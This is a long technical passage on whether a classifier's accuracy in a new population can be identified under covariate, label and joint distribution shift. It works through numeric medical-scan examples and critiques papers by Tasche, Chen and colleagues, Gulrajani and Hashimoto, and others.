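Selection can also depend on both the input and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey (2009) with describing such cases, including selection on a common effect of the two. For example, hospital admission could be an effect of both a disease and a shadow on the scan. Suppose the population is split equally between ill people with a shadow, ill people without one, healthy people with one, and healthy people without one. If a hospital admits everyone who is ill and has a shadow, but only a tenth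 of each other group, then 91% of its patients with a shadow are ill and 91% of its ill patients have a shadow. Both figures are 50% in the whole population, so a classifier tested on these patients and then used on everyone would face neither covariate shift nor label shift.

### Which shifts occur in practice

When target labels are available, researchers can check how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in P(y|x). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using five tabular datasets from the US census, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, mostly from different places, in which accuracy dropped by more than eight percentage points. They separated the two contributions by comparing the populations on inputs that are common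 in both.

In 87% of the pairs, the change in P(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop. The paper's introduction puts the share of drops primarily due to P(y|x) at 80%, but either figure is a large majority. Four of the detailed comparisons show how much the result can vary:

| Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
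| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by resampling people from California to change the mix of ages. Only about one of the ten points lost in the move to Puerto Rico came from the change in inputs, so an estimate that assumes covariate shift would probably have missed most of the drop.

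These results do not show how often covariate shift holds in general, because the 169 pairs include only large drops in accuracy. They also do not support label shift over covariate shift. Label shift changes P(y|x), but so do missing variables, which Liu and colleagues suspect are the main cause of the changes. For example, two states may differ in economic conditions that affect income but do not appear in census records.

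*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is a later version of the study, extended to eight datasets and 172 pairs. It again finds that changes in P(y|x) are the most common kind of shift, but this is not independent confirmation, because most of the authors and presumably much of the data are the same. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) discusses a similar problem in another field, the generalisation of study results from one population to another, where adjusting for observed variables often fails to account for the whole shift.

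Images may be different. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the inputs as prevalent in computer vision, because good human labels are consistent from one image to another. Liu and colleagues add that the pixels often contain most of the information needed to determine the label. This reasoning is convincing for a photograph of a dog, which people would call a dog in either population. It is less convincing for a medical scan labeled by a later biopsy, because patients with identical scans can have different biopsy results.

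Many real shifts may fit neither assumption. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) cites criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is enough for common problems of adapting a classifier to a new population. It studies a weaker assumption that allows both kinds of change at once.

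## What if inputs and labels both shift?

An assumption can allow both kinds of change and still identify accuracy, as long as it leaves few enough unknowns. To count them, suppose the source contains every combination of input and label that occurs in the target, and write w(x, y) = P_t(x, y)/P_s(x, y) for the factor by which each combination has become more or less common. The target inputs give one equation for each kind of input:

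P_t(x) = Σ_y P_s(x, y) · w(x, y).

With K kinds of input and L classes, w has K × L unknown values, but there are only K equations. Covariate shift makes w depend only on x, which leaves K unknowns. Label shift makes it depend only on y, which leaves L. A model of mixed shift lets w depend on both but restricts how. Even when there are no more unknowns than equations, the equations can still fail to determine w if some are redundant, as happens when two classes have the same distribution of inputs.

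### Label shift within known groups

The simplest mixed shift is label shift that differs between groups. Suppose the clinic sees two groups of patients, equally large in source and target, and both classes are equally common in each group in the source. In group 1, 90% of class 0 and 30% of class 1 show input a, as in the running example. In group 2 the figures are 70% and 10%. In the target, class 0 falls to 20% of group 1 and rises to 80% of group 2:

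| Source → target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of class 0 | 50% → 20% | 50% → 80% | 50% → 50% |
| Share of input a | 60% → 42% | 40% → 58% | 50% → 50% |
| Accuracy of f | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.74 |

The two changes cancel in the pooled data, so the share of a's and the class frequencies stay the same. But label shift, which holds within each group, fails in the whole population. Class 0 now comes mostly from group 2, where a's are rarer, so the share of class 0 that shows a has fallen from 80% to 74%. An analyst who assumes label shift for the whole population would wrongly report an unchanged accuracy of 0.80.

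Solving the linear system for class frequencies separately in each group gives the right answer. Group 1 has the same figures as the running example under label shift, so its accuracy is 0.74. In group 2, the share q of class 0 satisfies 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.58, so q = 0.8 and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the matching theorem for two classes. They assume that P(x|y, g) stays the same for every class y and group g, while the class frequencies in each group, and the sizes of the groups, may change. In the notation used here, their formula becomes

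A_t(f) = Σ_g P_t(g) · Σ_y P_t(y|g) · P_s(f(x) = y | y, g).

The last factor comes from labelled source data, and the target inputs determine the other two. Asiaee and Aryan state the theorem under the invariance assumption alone, but it also requires the two classes to have different input distributions in every group. Their corollary on estimation fills this gap by assuming a consistent estimator of the class frequencies.

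The user must know the groups in advance and have each target patient's group on record. Without that record, the target in the example looks exactly like the source, and accuracies of 0.80 and 0.74 both fit the data. The record alone does not determine the accuracy either, because an analyst who has it but assumes covariate shift given scan and group would report 0.8225.

Dividing the data also makes the estimates less precise. With 50 target inputs from group 1, the estimated share of class 0 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, even if the source rates are known exactly. Asiaee and Aryan found that the black-box and likelihood methods gave nearly identical results in their experiments, and they suggest this means that 500 or more unlabelled inputs per group are enough. They constructed the shifts to satisfy their assumption, so the experiments do not show how often it holds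 in practice.

### When the shifted features are unknown

A hospital may suspect that the patient mix has changed without knowing which characteristics matter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose an assumption for this case called sparse joint shift. The labels and at most m of the d input features may change together. Given the label and those features, the remaining features keep their distribution:

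P_t(x_rest | x_I, y) = P_s(x_rest | x_I, y) for some set I of at most m features.

The factor w then depends only on the label and the features in I. If the user knew I, this would be label shift within each group defined by those features. But the user specifies only m and has to infer from the data which features shifted.

Identifiability requires that no other set J of at most m features explain the same target inputs with a different joint law. Suppose I and J both explain them, with factors w(x_I, y) and v(x_J, y). Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

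Σ_y [w(x_I, y) − v(x_J, y)] · P_s(x, y) = 0 for every x.

If we hold all the features in I and J fixed and vary the others, the bracket for each class stays constant. So if the source distributions of the other features are linearly independent across classes, every bracket must be zero, and the two explanations are the same distribution. This linear independence is the condition in Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1, and it must hold for every possible J and every value of the fixed features. The shift has to be sparse because, if m is at least half of d, I and J together can include every feature, leaving none to vary.

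The two-group example has only two features, group and scan, so the condition fails for m = 1. Suppose the target consists of 33% group 1 with a, 22% group 1 with b, 15% group 2 with a and 30% group 2 with b. Two explanations fit:

| Feature that shifted | a, class 0 | a, class 1 | b, class 0 | b, class 1 | Accuracy of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Scan | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

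In the first row, the distribution of scans given group and class matches the source. In the second, the distribution of groups given scan and class matches the source. A third feature, such as a blood test, would resolve the ambiguity if its results differed between the classes for every combination of group and scan, and if the analyst could assume that at most one of the three features had shifted.

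Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, searches for weights that depend on few features and make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. For discrete features, it tries each set of m features, fits the weights by linear regression and keeps the set with the best fit. Chen and colleagues prove that this version finds the right set with high probability in large enough samples, under conditions that include linear independence and bounded weights. For continuous features, the user must also choose a family of weight functions.

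One experiment with SEES used COVID-19 test data to simulate a variant that affects older people more. The share of positive cases was 40% in both age groups in the source data, but 80% among the old and 50% among the young in the target data. Accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a label-shift method estimated 26.3 and a covariate-shift method 1.6. The simulated shift satisfied the assumption exactly, which favours SEES.

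Chen and colleagues also used data that differed by US state or by year, where nothing guarantees that the shift is sparse. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one kind of classifier:

| Data | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
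| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper's claimed error reduction of up to 66% is the drop from 5.0 to 1.7 in the last row. Compared with the label-shift method, the reduction in that row is 19%, and the discrete version does slightly worse than that method. SEES also did slightly worse under a simulated pure label shift, and its error often grew as more features shifted.

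Their workshop paper, *Is Unsupervised Performance Estimation Impossible When Both Covariates and Labels Shift?* (2022), concludes that such estimation is possible under the sparsity and independence conditions. Without those conditions, the two-worlds argument still applies.

### Tasche's analysis of sparse joint shift

Tasche generalises the definition by replacing the set I with any summary T(x) of the input, such as an age bracket. If sparse joint shift holds for one summary, it also holds for every finer one. Label shift is the case where T is constant, so it implies sparse joint shift for every T. A user who is unsure which characteristics matter can therefore include extra ones without making the assumption false. However, each group then has fewer examples, and its classes may become harder to distinguish.

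Tasche suggests using this fact to check whether label shift holds. If it does, solving the linear system for each group and adding up the results should give the same overall class frequencies as solving it once for everyone. But the check can miss a failure. In the first two-group example, both calculations put class 0 at 50%, although label shift does not hold for the population. Comparing the groups reveals the failure. Because the overall class frequencies are unchanged, label shift would leave class 0 at 50% of each group, but it makes up 20% of one and 80% of the other.

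Tasche also expects sparse joint shift to be identifiable "most of the time", because a reasonably accurate classifier usually provides the required independence. This is too optimistic when the classifier relies on features that might have shifted. In the ambiguous example above, f is right on 80% of the source, but its prediction depends only on the scan, so its predictions cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations.

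Neither covariate shift nor sparse joint shift implies the other, but both hold in one case that the analyst can partly check without labels. Suppose inputs within each group have the same distribution in source and target, so that only the group sizes differ. If sparse joint shift holds for those groups and the inputs can distinguish the classes, the class frequencies within each group must also be unchanged. P(y|x) then stays the same, and weighting the source by group gives the right accuracy.

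Finding the right summary remains difficult. In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023), Tasche points out inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could hamper the search for the best solution, and proposes improvements. He describes the choice of summary as an open problem when theory does not supply one. Theory sometimes does in medicine. For example, he suggests it is plausible that the error rates of a test for an infection differ between two populations but are the same among people of the same age group and sex.

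### Factorizable joint shift

He and colleagues (2021) proposed an assumption that names no features at all. Under factorizable joint shift, the factor splits into one part for the input and one for the label:

w(x, y) = u(x) · v(y).

Covariate shift is the case where v is constant, and label shift is the case where u is constant. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* proves that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, a study might recruit patients by diagnosis and then keep some of them based on their scans.

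The assumption seems to spare the analyst the choice between covariate shift and label shift. But Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, showed that target inputs do not identify it. For any positive v, the choice

u(x) = P_t(x) / Σ_y P_s(x, y) · v(y)

reproduces the target inputs exactly. There are K + L − 1 unknowns, since multiplying u by a constant and dividing v by it changes nothing, and only K equations. More kinds of input do not help, because each one brings its own unknown value of u.

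In the running example, the whole ambiguity comes down to the ratio r = v(1)/v(0). The odds of class 1 are 1 to 3 for a and 7 to 1 for b in the source, and the shift multiplies both by r. Accuracy in the target is therefore

A_t(f) = 0.42 · 3/(3 + r) + 0.58 · 7r/(1 + 7r).

| r | Share of class 1 in the target | Accuracy of f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.65 |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 61% | 0.8225 |
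| 4 (label shift) | 80% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.63 |

Accuracy could be anything from just above 0.42 to about 0.824.

He et al. proposed joint importance aligning, a method for estimating u and v from target inputs. Tasche recommends using it cautiously. When several pairs of factors fit the data, the pair such a method returns must depend on something other than the data, such as a penalty in the algorithm.

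When there are two classes, outside knowledge of the target's class frequencies identifies the shift, since Tasche proves that exactly one solution then exists. If a disease registry showed that class 1 made up 80% of the target, r would be 4 and accuracy would be 0.74. At 70%, r would be about 1.9 and accuracy about 0.80. The registry figure would not be enough without the assumption.

### A common change in every class

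An extra restriction can replace the registry. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that the distribution of inputs changes by the same factor in every class:

P_t(x|y) = h(x) · P_s(x|y) for every class y.

Label shift is the special case where h is 1 everywhere. The probabilities within each class must add up to 1, so h must average to 1 over the source inputs of each class. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that the general case is factorizable joint shift with exactly that constraint. The constraint removes L − 1 unknowns, which leaves K unknowns for K equations.

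Lang and Liu prove that the target law is identifiable if the class distributions P_s(x|y) are also linearly independent and every class still occurs in the target. If h is positive everywhere, there is a short proof. Let m(x) = Σ_y P_t(y) · P_s(x|y), so that P_t(x) = h(x) · m(x), and suppose a second solution has h′ and m′.

1. Since h averages to 1 in every class, it also averages to 1 over any mixture of the classes. Hence Σ_x h(x) · m′(x) = 1, and likewise Σ_x h′(x) · m(x) = 1.
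2. Because h · m = h′ · m′ = P_t, these sums are the averages of m′/m and m/m′ over the target inputs. The two averages add up to 2.
3. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only if the number is 1. So m′ = m for every input, and linear independence makes the class frequencies equal.

With the two inputs of the running example, the constraint forces h to be 1, and the model reduces to label shift. With three inputs, h can differ from 1. The previous section divided the a's into two patterns, one found in 60% of class 0 and 10% of class 1, the other in 30% and 20%. Target shares of 30% and 12% for these patterns ruled out label shift, but they are consistent with a common factor h of about 1.22 for the first pattern, 0.52 for the second and 1.10 for b. Class 0 then makes up 29% of the target, and the accuracy of f is about 0.81.

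Lang and Liu estimate the class frequencies without estimating h, using a likelihood method like the one for label shift. Multiplying these frequencies by the source accuracies of 90% and 70% would give the wrong overall accuracy, 0.76, because h has changed the class accuracies to about 89% and 77%. To get the correct accuracy, an analyst can compute P_t(y|x) from the new class frequencies and average it over the observed target inputs.

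The user does not have to name any features but must have reason to believe that the factor is the same in every class. Lang and Liu motivate this assumption with COVID-19, after which the symptoms of patients with a given disease may have changed, but that does not imply an equal change for every disease. The new scanner from the previous section, which adds a shadow to 30% of the scans without one, violates the assumption. It multiplies the share of a's by 0.7 in both classes, but the share of b's by 3.7 among the healthy and by only 1.13 among the ill.

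Recruiting patients by diagnosis and then favouring scans with a shadow also violates the assumption, because the second step keeps more of the ill than of the healthy and so gives u a different average in each class. We can rarely detect such a violation from the target inputs, because the model has as many unknowns as equations. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* notes that the model sometimes cannot fit the data exactly, in which case the data refute it.

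### Exponential tilting by group

Estimating each group separately becomes impractical when the groups are defined by a continuous feature such as age in years. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, handle this for two classes by restricting how the shift varies across groups. They divide the input into group features x₁, such as age and sex, and other features x₂, such as symptoms. As in sparse joint shift with known features, the distribution of x₂ given x₁ and the label stays the same. They add the requirement that the logarithm of the factor be linear in the group features:

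w(x, y) = exp(α_y + β_y · x₁).

This is called exponential tilting. Setting both β's to zero gives label shift. If age is the only group feature, the model has four unknowns, an α and a β for each class, no matter how many ages occur.

At a fixed age, write w₀ and w₁ for the factors of the two classes and g for P_s(1|x). The target inputs then satisfy

P_t(x)/P_s(x) = w₀ · (1 − g) + w₁ · g.

If patients of that age have different symptoms and therefore different values of g, two such values are enough to solve for w₀ and w₁. In group 1 of the first example, g is 0.25 for a and 0.875 for b, and the ratios are 0.7 and 1.45, so w₀ = 0.4 and w₁ = 1.6. Repeating this at a second age determines the lines for log w₀ and log w₁, and therefore the shift at every other age.

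Cheng and colleagues' conditions for identifiability generalise this reasoning:

- Every input has a source probability of class 1 strictly between 0 and 1.
- With d group features, there are d + 1 values of x₁ at which the probability of class 1 varies with x₂.
- Those values do not all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. For two group features, this means three points that are not on one line.

They describe these conditions as easy to verify, which is reasonable because all three concern the source, where labels are available. The user must still choose the group features, and the target inputs cannot in general confirm that symptoms have the same distribution at each age and disease status. The log-linear form is another assumption. If an outbreak raised the disease rate only among the middle-aged, a straight line in age could not describe the change, and the model would spread the increase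 over the young and the old. Adding age squared as a group feature would allow a peak in the middle but would add two more unknowns.

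## Do invariant features make accuracy identifiable?

A medical scan shows the shadow a radiologist looks for, but also the scanner's noise and the lettering at the edge. Noise and lettering differ from one hospital to the next, while a shadow may mean the same thing everywhere. An invariant feature is a function h(x) of the input whose relation to the label is the same in source and target. (From here on, h stands for such a feature and no longer for the common factor of the previous section.)

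### Two forms of invariance

Garg and colleagues extend both classic assumptions to features:

- In generalised covariate shift, P(y|h(x)) stays the same, and every value of h that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- In generalised label shift, P(h(x)|y) stays the same, and every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

Suppose the classifier f uses h and nothing else. The earlier formulas then hold with h in place of x. In the first form, the analyst weights source examples by how common their feature value has become:

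A_t(f) = E_s[w(h(x)) · 1{f(x) = y}], where w(h) = P_t(h)/P_s(h).

In the second form, the analyst finds P_t(y) by solving the label-shift equations for h, P_t(h) = Σ_y P_s(h|y) · P_t(y), under the same linear independence condition. The analyst then averages the class accuracies as before.

In the running example, let h record whether a scan has a shadow, with values a and b. The accuracy of f is again 0.8225 in the first form and 0.74 in the second, so the analyst has to know both which feature and which relation is invariant.

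The advantage over the classic assumptions is that the rest of the image may change. If every target scan comes from a new scanner with different noise, no target image occurs in the source, and the weights P_t(x)/P_s(x) are undefined. But scans with and without a shadow occur in both populations, so the weights for h are defined, and only two need to be estimated.

### Classifiers that use other features

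Most image classifiers use the whole image. For these, Garg and colleagues add the assumption that the label is independent of x given h(x), so that the rest of the input says nothing more about the label. If this also holds in the target, P_t(y|x) equals P_t(y|h(x)), which either form of invariance determines. The accuracy of every classifier is then identifiable:

A_t(f) = Σ_x P_t(x) · P_t(y = f(x) | h(x)).

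Garg and colleagues say that replacing x with h(x) in the earlier equations gives consistent estimates. For the weighting formula, this holds for a classifier that uses only h, but it can fail for others. Suppose some scans carry a marker from a portable machine, and the marker is unrelated to disease among scans with the same h. A classifier g predicts class 1 only when a scan has both a shadow and the marker. Among scans with a shadow, half of those in the source and all of those in the target have the marker.

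In the first form, 87.5% of patients with a shadow are ill in both populations. Among source scans with a shadow, g is right for 87.5% of those with a marker and 12.5% of those without, or 50% overall. Weighting by h applies this 50% to the target and gives 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.605. But g makes the same predictions as f in the target, so its accuracy there is 0.8225. The formula above gives the correct value because it uses g's predictions on the target inputs.

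The independence assumption is strong. With the first form, it implies that P(y|x) is the same for every input that occurs in both populations, which is covariate shift with a weaker overlap requirement. With the second, it implies that the probability of each input within a class changes by a factor, P_t(x|h)/P_s(x|h), that is the same for every class, as in Lang and Liu's model. Labelled data can test the independence in the source, but it may fail unnoticed in the target, for example if the new hospital uses its portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds.

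Without independence in the target, accuracy is only partially identified. Take two classes and fix one value of h. Among target inputs with that value, let η be the probability of class 1 and φ the share for which f predicts class 1. The analyst knows η from the invariance and φ from running the classifier, but does not know p, the share of these inputs for which f predicts class 1 and the label is 1.

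1. The classifier correctly predicts class 1 for a share p and correctly predicts class 0 for a share 1 − η − φ + p. The rate of correct answers is therefore 1 − η − φ + 2p.
2. The share p cannot exceed η or φ. It also cannot be below 0 or below η + φ − 1.
3. Putting in the smallest and the largest p, the rate of correct answers lies between |1 − η − φ| and 1 − |η − φ|.

Suppose 90% of patients with a certain feature value are ill, and the classifier predicts disease for 60% of them. Then p, the proportion of these patients who are both ill and predicted to be ill, lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and the classifier is right for between 50% and 70% of them. Both ends of the range are possible because the other features may relate to the label in any way that leaves P(y|h) at 90%.

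The interval's width is twice the smallest of η, 1 − η, φ and 1 − φ. It shrinks to a point when f makes the same prediction for every input with that value of h, or when h determines the label. For overall accuracy, the analyst averages the lower ends and the upper ends over the target's values of h. Suppose a classifier in the running example predicts class 1 for 20% of target a's and 60% of target b's:

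| Invariant relation | Correct among a's | Correct among b's | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(y\|h) | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.475 to 0.725 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| P(h\|y) | 0.23 to 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.63 |

The classifier's source accuracy does not narrow these intervals, because the classifier may have been right 95% of the time in the source by relying on a marker that has since lost its connection to disease.

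### Can the data show which feature is invariant?

So far the analyst has known h. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, study the problem of choosing it from a list of candidates. In their illustration, inputs are points in a plane, and the two candidates are horizontal and vertical position. The learner knows that at least one of them allows perfect classification in both populations, using the same rule. How much data it takes to find that one depends on the case:

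- If horizontal position classifies the source poorly, labelled source data are enough to rule it out.
- If both classify the source perfectly but the target points have horizontal positions unlike any in the source, unlabelled target data rule it out.
- If both classify the source perfectly and both place the target points near source points, no amount of such data can decide between them when they imply different labels.

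Four points illustrate the third case. The source consists of (0, 0) with class 0 and (1, 1) with class 1, and the target consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the two points equally common in each population. A classifier that predicts the first coordinate is always right on the source. On the target, it is always right if the first coordinate is the invariant one and always wrong if the second is. Each coordinate is 0 half the time in both populations, so the coordinates' individual distributions don't show which one is invariant. Knowing that an invariant feature exists only narrows the possible target accuracies to 0 and 1.

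Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this into a general condition for learning an accurate classifier. Consider the candidates that allow optimal classification of the source, with a gap between the classes, and place every target input near some source input. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough if and only if every such candidate also gives the right labels in the target. The analyst cannot check this condition because it depends on target labels. When it fails, adding a few target labels may be enough to learn an accurate classifier, and in the four-point example one is enough.

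Their condition concerns finding the best decision, which is easier than finding that decision's accuracy. It requires only that the most probable label for nearby feature values be the same in both populations. The condition would still hold if class 1 were the correct label for 95% of source inputs with some feature value and 60% of target inputs with the same value. To calculate accuracy, the analyst needs one of the two stronger forms of invariance.

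### Why matching the distributions does not settle it

Many domain adaptation methods look for a feature that predicts the source labels and has the same distribution in source and target. Both coordinates of the four-point example meet these criteria perfectly, so such a method may choose either. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature "label-flipping" if its correlation with a class has opposite signs in source and target. They prove that even when the feature distributions match exactly, the values that belong to one class in the source can belong to another in the target.

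Matching can also reject the right feature. If disease has become more common, the share of scans with a shadow rises, from 40% to 58% in the running example, even though P(h|y) is unchanged. A method that requires equal distributions would then discard the shadow.

In *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022) examine a version of matching in which each target input corresponds to exactly one source input. A map T is admissible if the mapped target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. It is label-preserving if each target input x has the same label probabilities as the source input T(x). An analyst who knows a map with both properties knows P_t(y|x), and therefore the accuracy of every classifier. Gulrajani and Hashimoto note that a spurious map, which is admissible but not label-preserving, can give wrong predictions even when its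 measured loss on held-out data is zero.

Spurious maps come from symmetries of the source distribution. If T₁ and T₂ are both admissible linear maps, then undoing T₁ and applying T₂ transforms the source distribution into itself. So if the identity is the only linear transformation that leaves the source distribution unchanged, there is at most one admissible linear map. This condition fails for a uniform distribution on a circle, where every rotation is admissible. If the upper half is class 1 and the lower half is class 0, a map off by 90 degrees mislabels half of the inputs, and a map off by 180 degrees mislabels all of them.

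Gulrajani and Hashimoto give conditions that exclude such symmetries:

- For maps that only rotate or reflect, the matrix of second moments (averages of products of two coordinates) must have distinct eigenvalues, which rules out rotations. The distribution along each eigenvector must also differ from its mirror image, which rules out reflections.
- For general linear maps, the analyst first rescales the data so that the spread is equal in every direction. Any remaining symmetry is then a rotation or reflection, but the second moments can no longer reveal it. The third moments can, provided that they split into simple components in only one way, with as many independent components as dimensions and no two of equal weight.

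Third moments are hard to estimate and decompose, so Gulrajani and Hashimoto also offer a test that avoids them. The test applies a random rotation or reflection to part of the data, then runs a matching algorithm to recover that transformation. If the distribution had a symmetry, the algorithm would sometimes return a different transformation. If it consistently recovers the right one over repeated trials, that bounds how far apart two admissible maps can send the same input.

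They ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. At 95% confidence, any two admissible linear maps send an input of length 1 to points at most 0.56 apart. This limit was slightly too large, because the median distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label was 0.51. With a million synthetic variations of the original images, the limit fell to 0.16, but that result applies to the enlarged collection. The certificate also doesn't cover nonlinear maps, and the margin is smaller for the half of the digits that are closer than the median to another class.

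A map can be unique and still be wrong. The guarantee assumes that an admissible, label-preserving map exists, which implies that the class frequencies have not changed. Suppose the share of a's in the running example had fallen from 60% to 40%. The only one-to-one map that matches the frequencies sends target a's to source b's and vice versa. This map implies that f's accuracy is now 20%, but if the shift is really covariate shift, the accuracy is 82.5%. A disease registry that showed a change in the class frequencies would rule out such a map.

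When several maps are admissible, Gulrajani and Hashimoto propose reporting the worst case. Let s be a classifier for the source and f the one whose target accuracy is in question. If one of the admissible maps is label-preserving, then

error_t(f) ≤ error_s(s) + max_T P_t(f(x) ≠ s(T(x))).

Each map T gives the target a set of labels, s(T(x)). For the correct map, these labels are wrong as often as s is wrong on the source, and f can be wrong only where it disagrees with them or where they are wrong. Any of the maps could be the correct one, so the bound adds the error rate of s on the source to the largest disagreement. If s errs on 3% of the source, and f disagrees with the labels from three maps on 2%, 5% and 30% of the target, then f errs on at most 33% of the target.

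For neural networks nobody can list all admissible maps, so Gulrajani and Hashimoto use a few found by restarting a matching algorithm from random starting points. The result is a heuristic because the restarts can miss a map. If they had missed the third map, the reported limit would have been 8%, even if that map was the correct one. In a test with 27 models of three types, trained on MNIST and used on another digit dataset, the estimate correctly bounded accuracy and ranked the three types. The usual measure of how well source and target features match was unrelated to accuracy across the types.

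### What several labelled sources add

A second labelled source can rule out features that one source alone cannot. In the four-point example, suppose another hospital supplies the point (0, 1) with class 0. The second coordinate then no longer predicts the label across both sources, so only the first coordinate remains.

Wu and colleagues build on this idea for the second form of invariance. Their "conditionally invariant components" are features whose distribution within each class is the same in every source and in the target. The procedure has three steps:

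1. Using all the labelled sources, find a feature that predicts the label and has the same distribution within each class in every source.
2. Use a classifier based on that feature to solve the label-shift equations for the target's class frequencies.
3. Weight the source examples by class, which gives the target accuracy of any classifier that uses only invariant features.

The first step uses no target data, so it can only find features that are stable across the sources. Wu and colleagues derive conditions under which this stability extends to the target. In their model, the label generates the input, and each population shifts the average input of each class by its own amount. For linear features, the stability extends if the target's shifts lie in directions in which the sources also differ. When the shifts are random and normally distributed, the number of sources must grow at least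 in proportion to the number of directions. If the source hospitals' images differ only in brightness, a feature that depends on contrast will look invariant, but it will change at a target hospital whose images have a different contrast.

In one of their simulations, all ten input variables shifted between populations, so no invariant feature existed, and the target's shift was roughly ten times as large as those among the three sources. A classifier trained to use features that were stable across the sources was right, on average, on 87.4% of source examples and 55.9% of target examples. Even when some features are invariant across the sources and target, another feature can pass the check on the sources and then change in the target. Wu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they remark that, if such invariant components exist, a feature that passes the check on the sources is also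 invariant in the target.

If a classifier c uses only invariant features, it can also help assess classifiers that use other features. If class frequencies are also unchanged, c has the same error rate in source and target. Wu and colleagues prove that, in this case, the change in any classifier's error rate differs from the change in its disagreement with c by at most twice c's error rate. For example, suppose c errs on 5% of inputs and another classifier, f, errs on 2% of the source. If f disagrees with c on 6% of the source and 40% of the target, then f's target error is between 26% and 46%.

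A simpler argument gives a narrower interval. Wherever c is right, f is wrong exactly when it disagrees with c, so f's error rate differs from the disagreement rate by at most 5 points. The target error of f is therefore between 35% and 45%. This interval always lies within the theorem's, because the theorem uses the same argument twice, once in each population.

Wu and colleagues suggest restricting the comparison to a region where c is especially accurate, such as inputs on which it is confident. Their corollary is stated for any region, but it holds only if the region is defined by the invariant features. Otherwise c could be wrong on every target input in the region. Their example of a high-confidence region meets this requirement.

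A known invariant feature can help to find others. Wu and colleagues propose matching the joint distribution of a new feature and the known one, instead of the new feature's distribution alone. Joint matching detects a label-flipping feature because its relation to the known feature has reversed. In their model with equal class frequencies, if the known feature is linear and has a different average in every class, any linear feature that passes the joint match is also invariant.

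Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, assume that hidden variables generate each input, and that these variables and the label form a causal network with the same links in every population. The strength and shape of any link may change, so no feature needs to have a fixed relation to the label. For a picture of a horse, the hidden variables could include the head, a saddle and the background.

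Their argument sorts the hidden variables that matter for the label into its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. If the analyst can separate these groups, P_t(y|x) depends on two quantities: the probability of the label given its causes, and the distribution of the effects given the label and their other causes. Ng and colleagues prove that unlabelled target inputs determine both under conditions that include the following:

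- The function that turns hidden variables into inputs is invertible and the same everywhere.
- The populations differ in enough independent ways. With n hidden variables and k direct links among them, the theorem asks for at least 2n + k + 1 populations, or 12 for four variables with three links.
- For each class, the distribution of the effects varies between populations through a small number of parameters, and there are enough sources to learn how.
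- The distributions that different classes can produce are linearly independent, as in label shift.

The theorem also restricts which hidden variables may be closely linked across the three groups. Ng and colleagues tested their method on two image collections with four populations each, which leaves three labelled sources for each target. The method was more accurate on average than the earlier methods they compared it with, but the theorem requires more than three sources when there are two or more hidden variables. The experiments therefore show that the method can work well in practice, but not that the theorem's conditions held.

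The theorem also assumes that the target's inputs arise through the same function as the sources' inputs, and that its changes belong to the family of changes that the sources reveal. As with label shift, target inputs that no member of that family can reproduce would refute this assumption, but a good match would not confirm it.

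## Can assumptions about the models replace assumptions about the shift?

The accuracy of one fixed classifier can be identifiable even when P_t(y|x) is not, as the laws Q and Q′ showed. In the running example, an analyst needs only the sum u + v, not u and v separately.

Some methods make assumptions about a model's errors instead of about the relation between inputs and labels. Some of these assume that a classifier's confidence reflects how often it is right, and others assume that several models make their errors independently.

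### Average confidence

Let s(x) be the probability that f reports for its predicted class, called its confidence. The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence over target inputs, and its error is

E_t[s(x)] − A_t(f) = E_t[s(x) − P_t(y = f(x) | x)].

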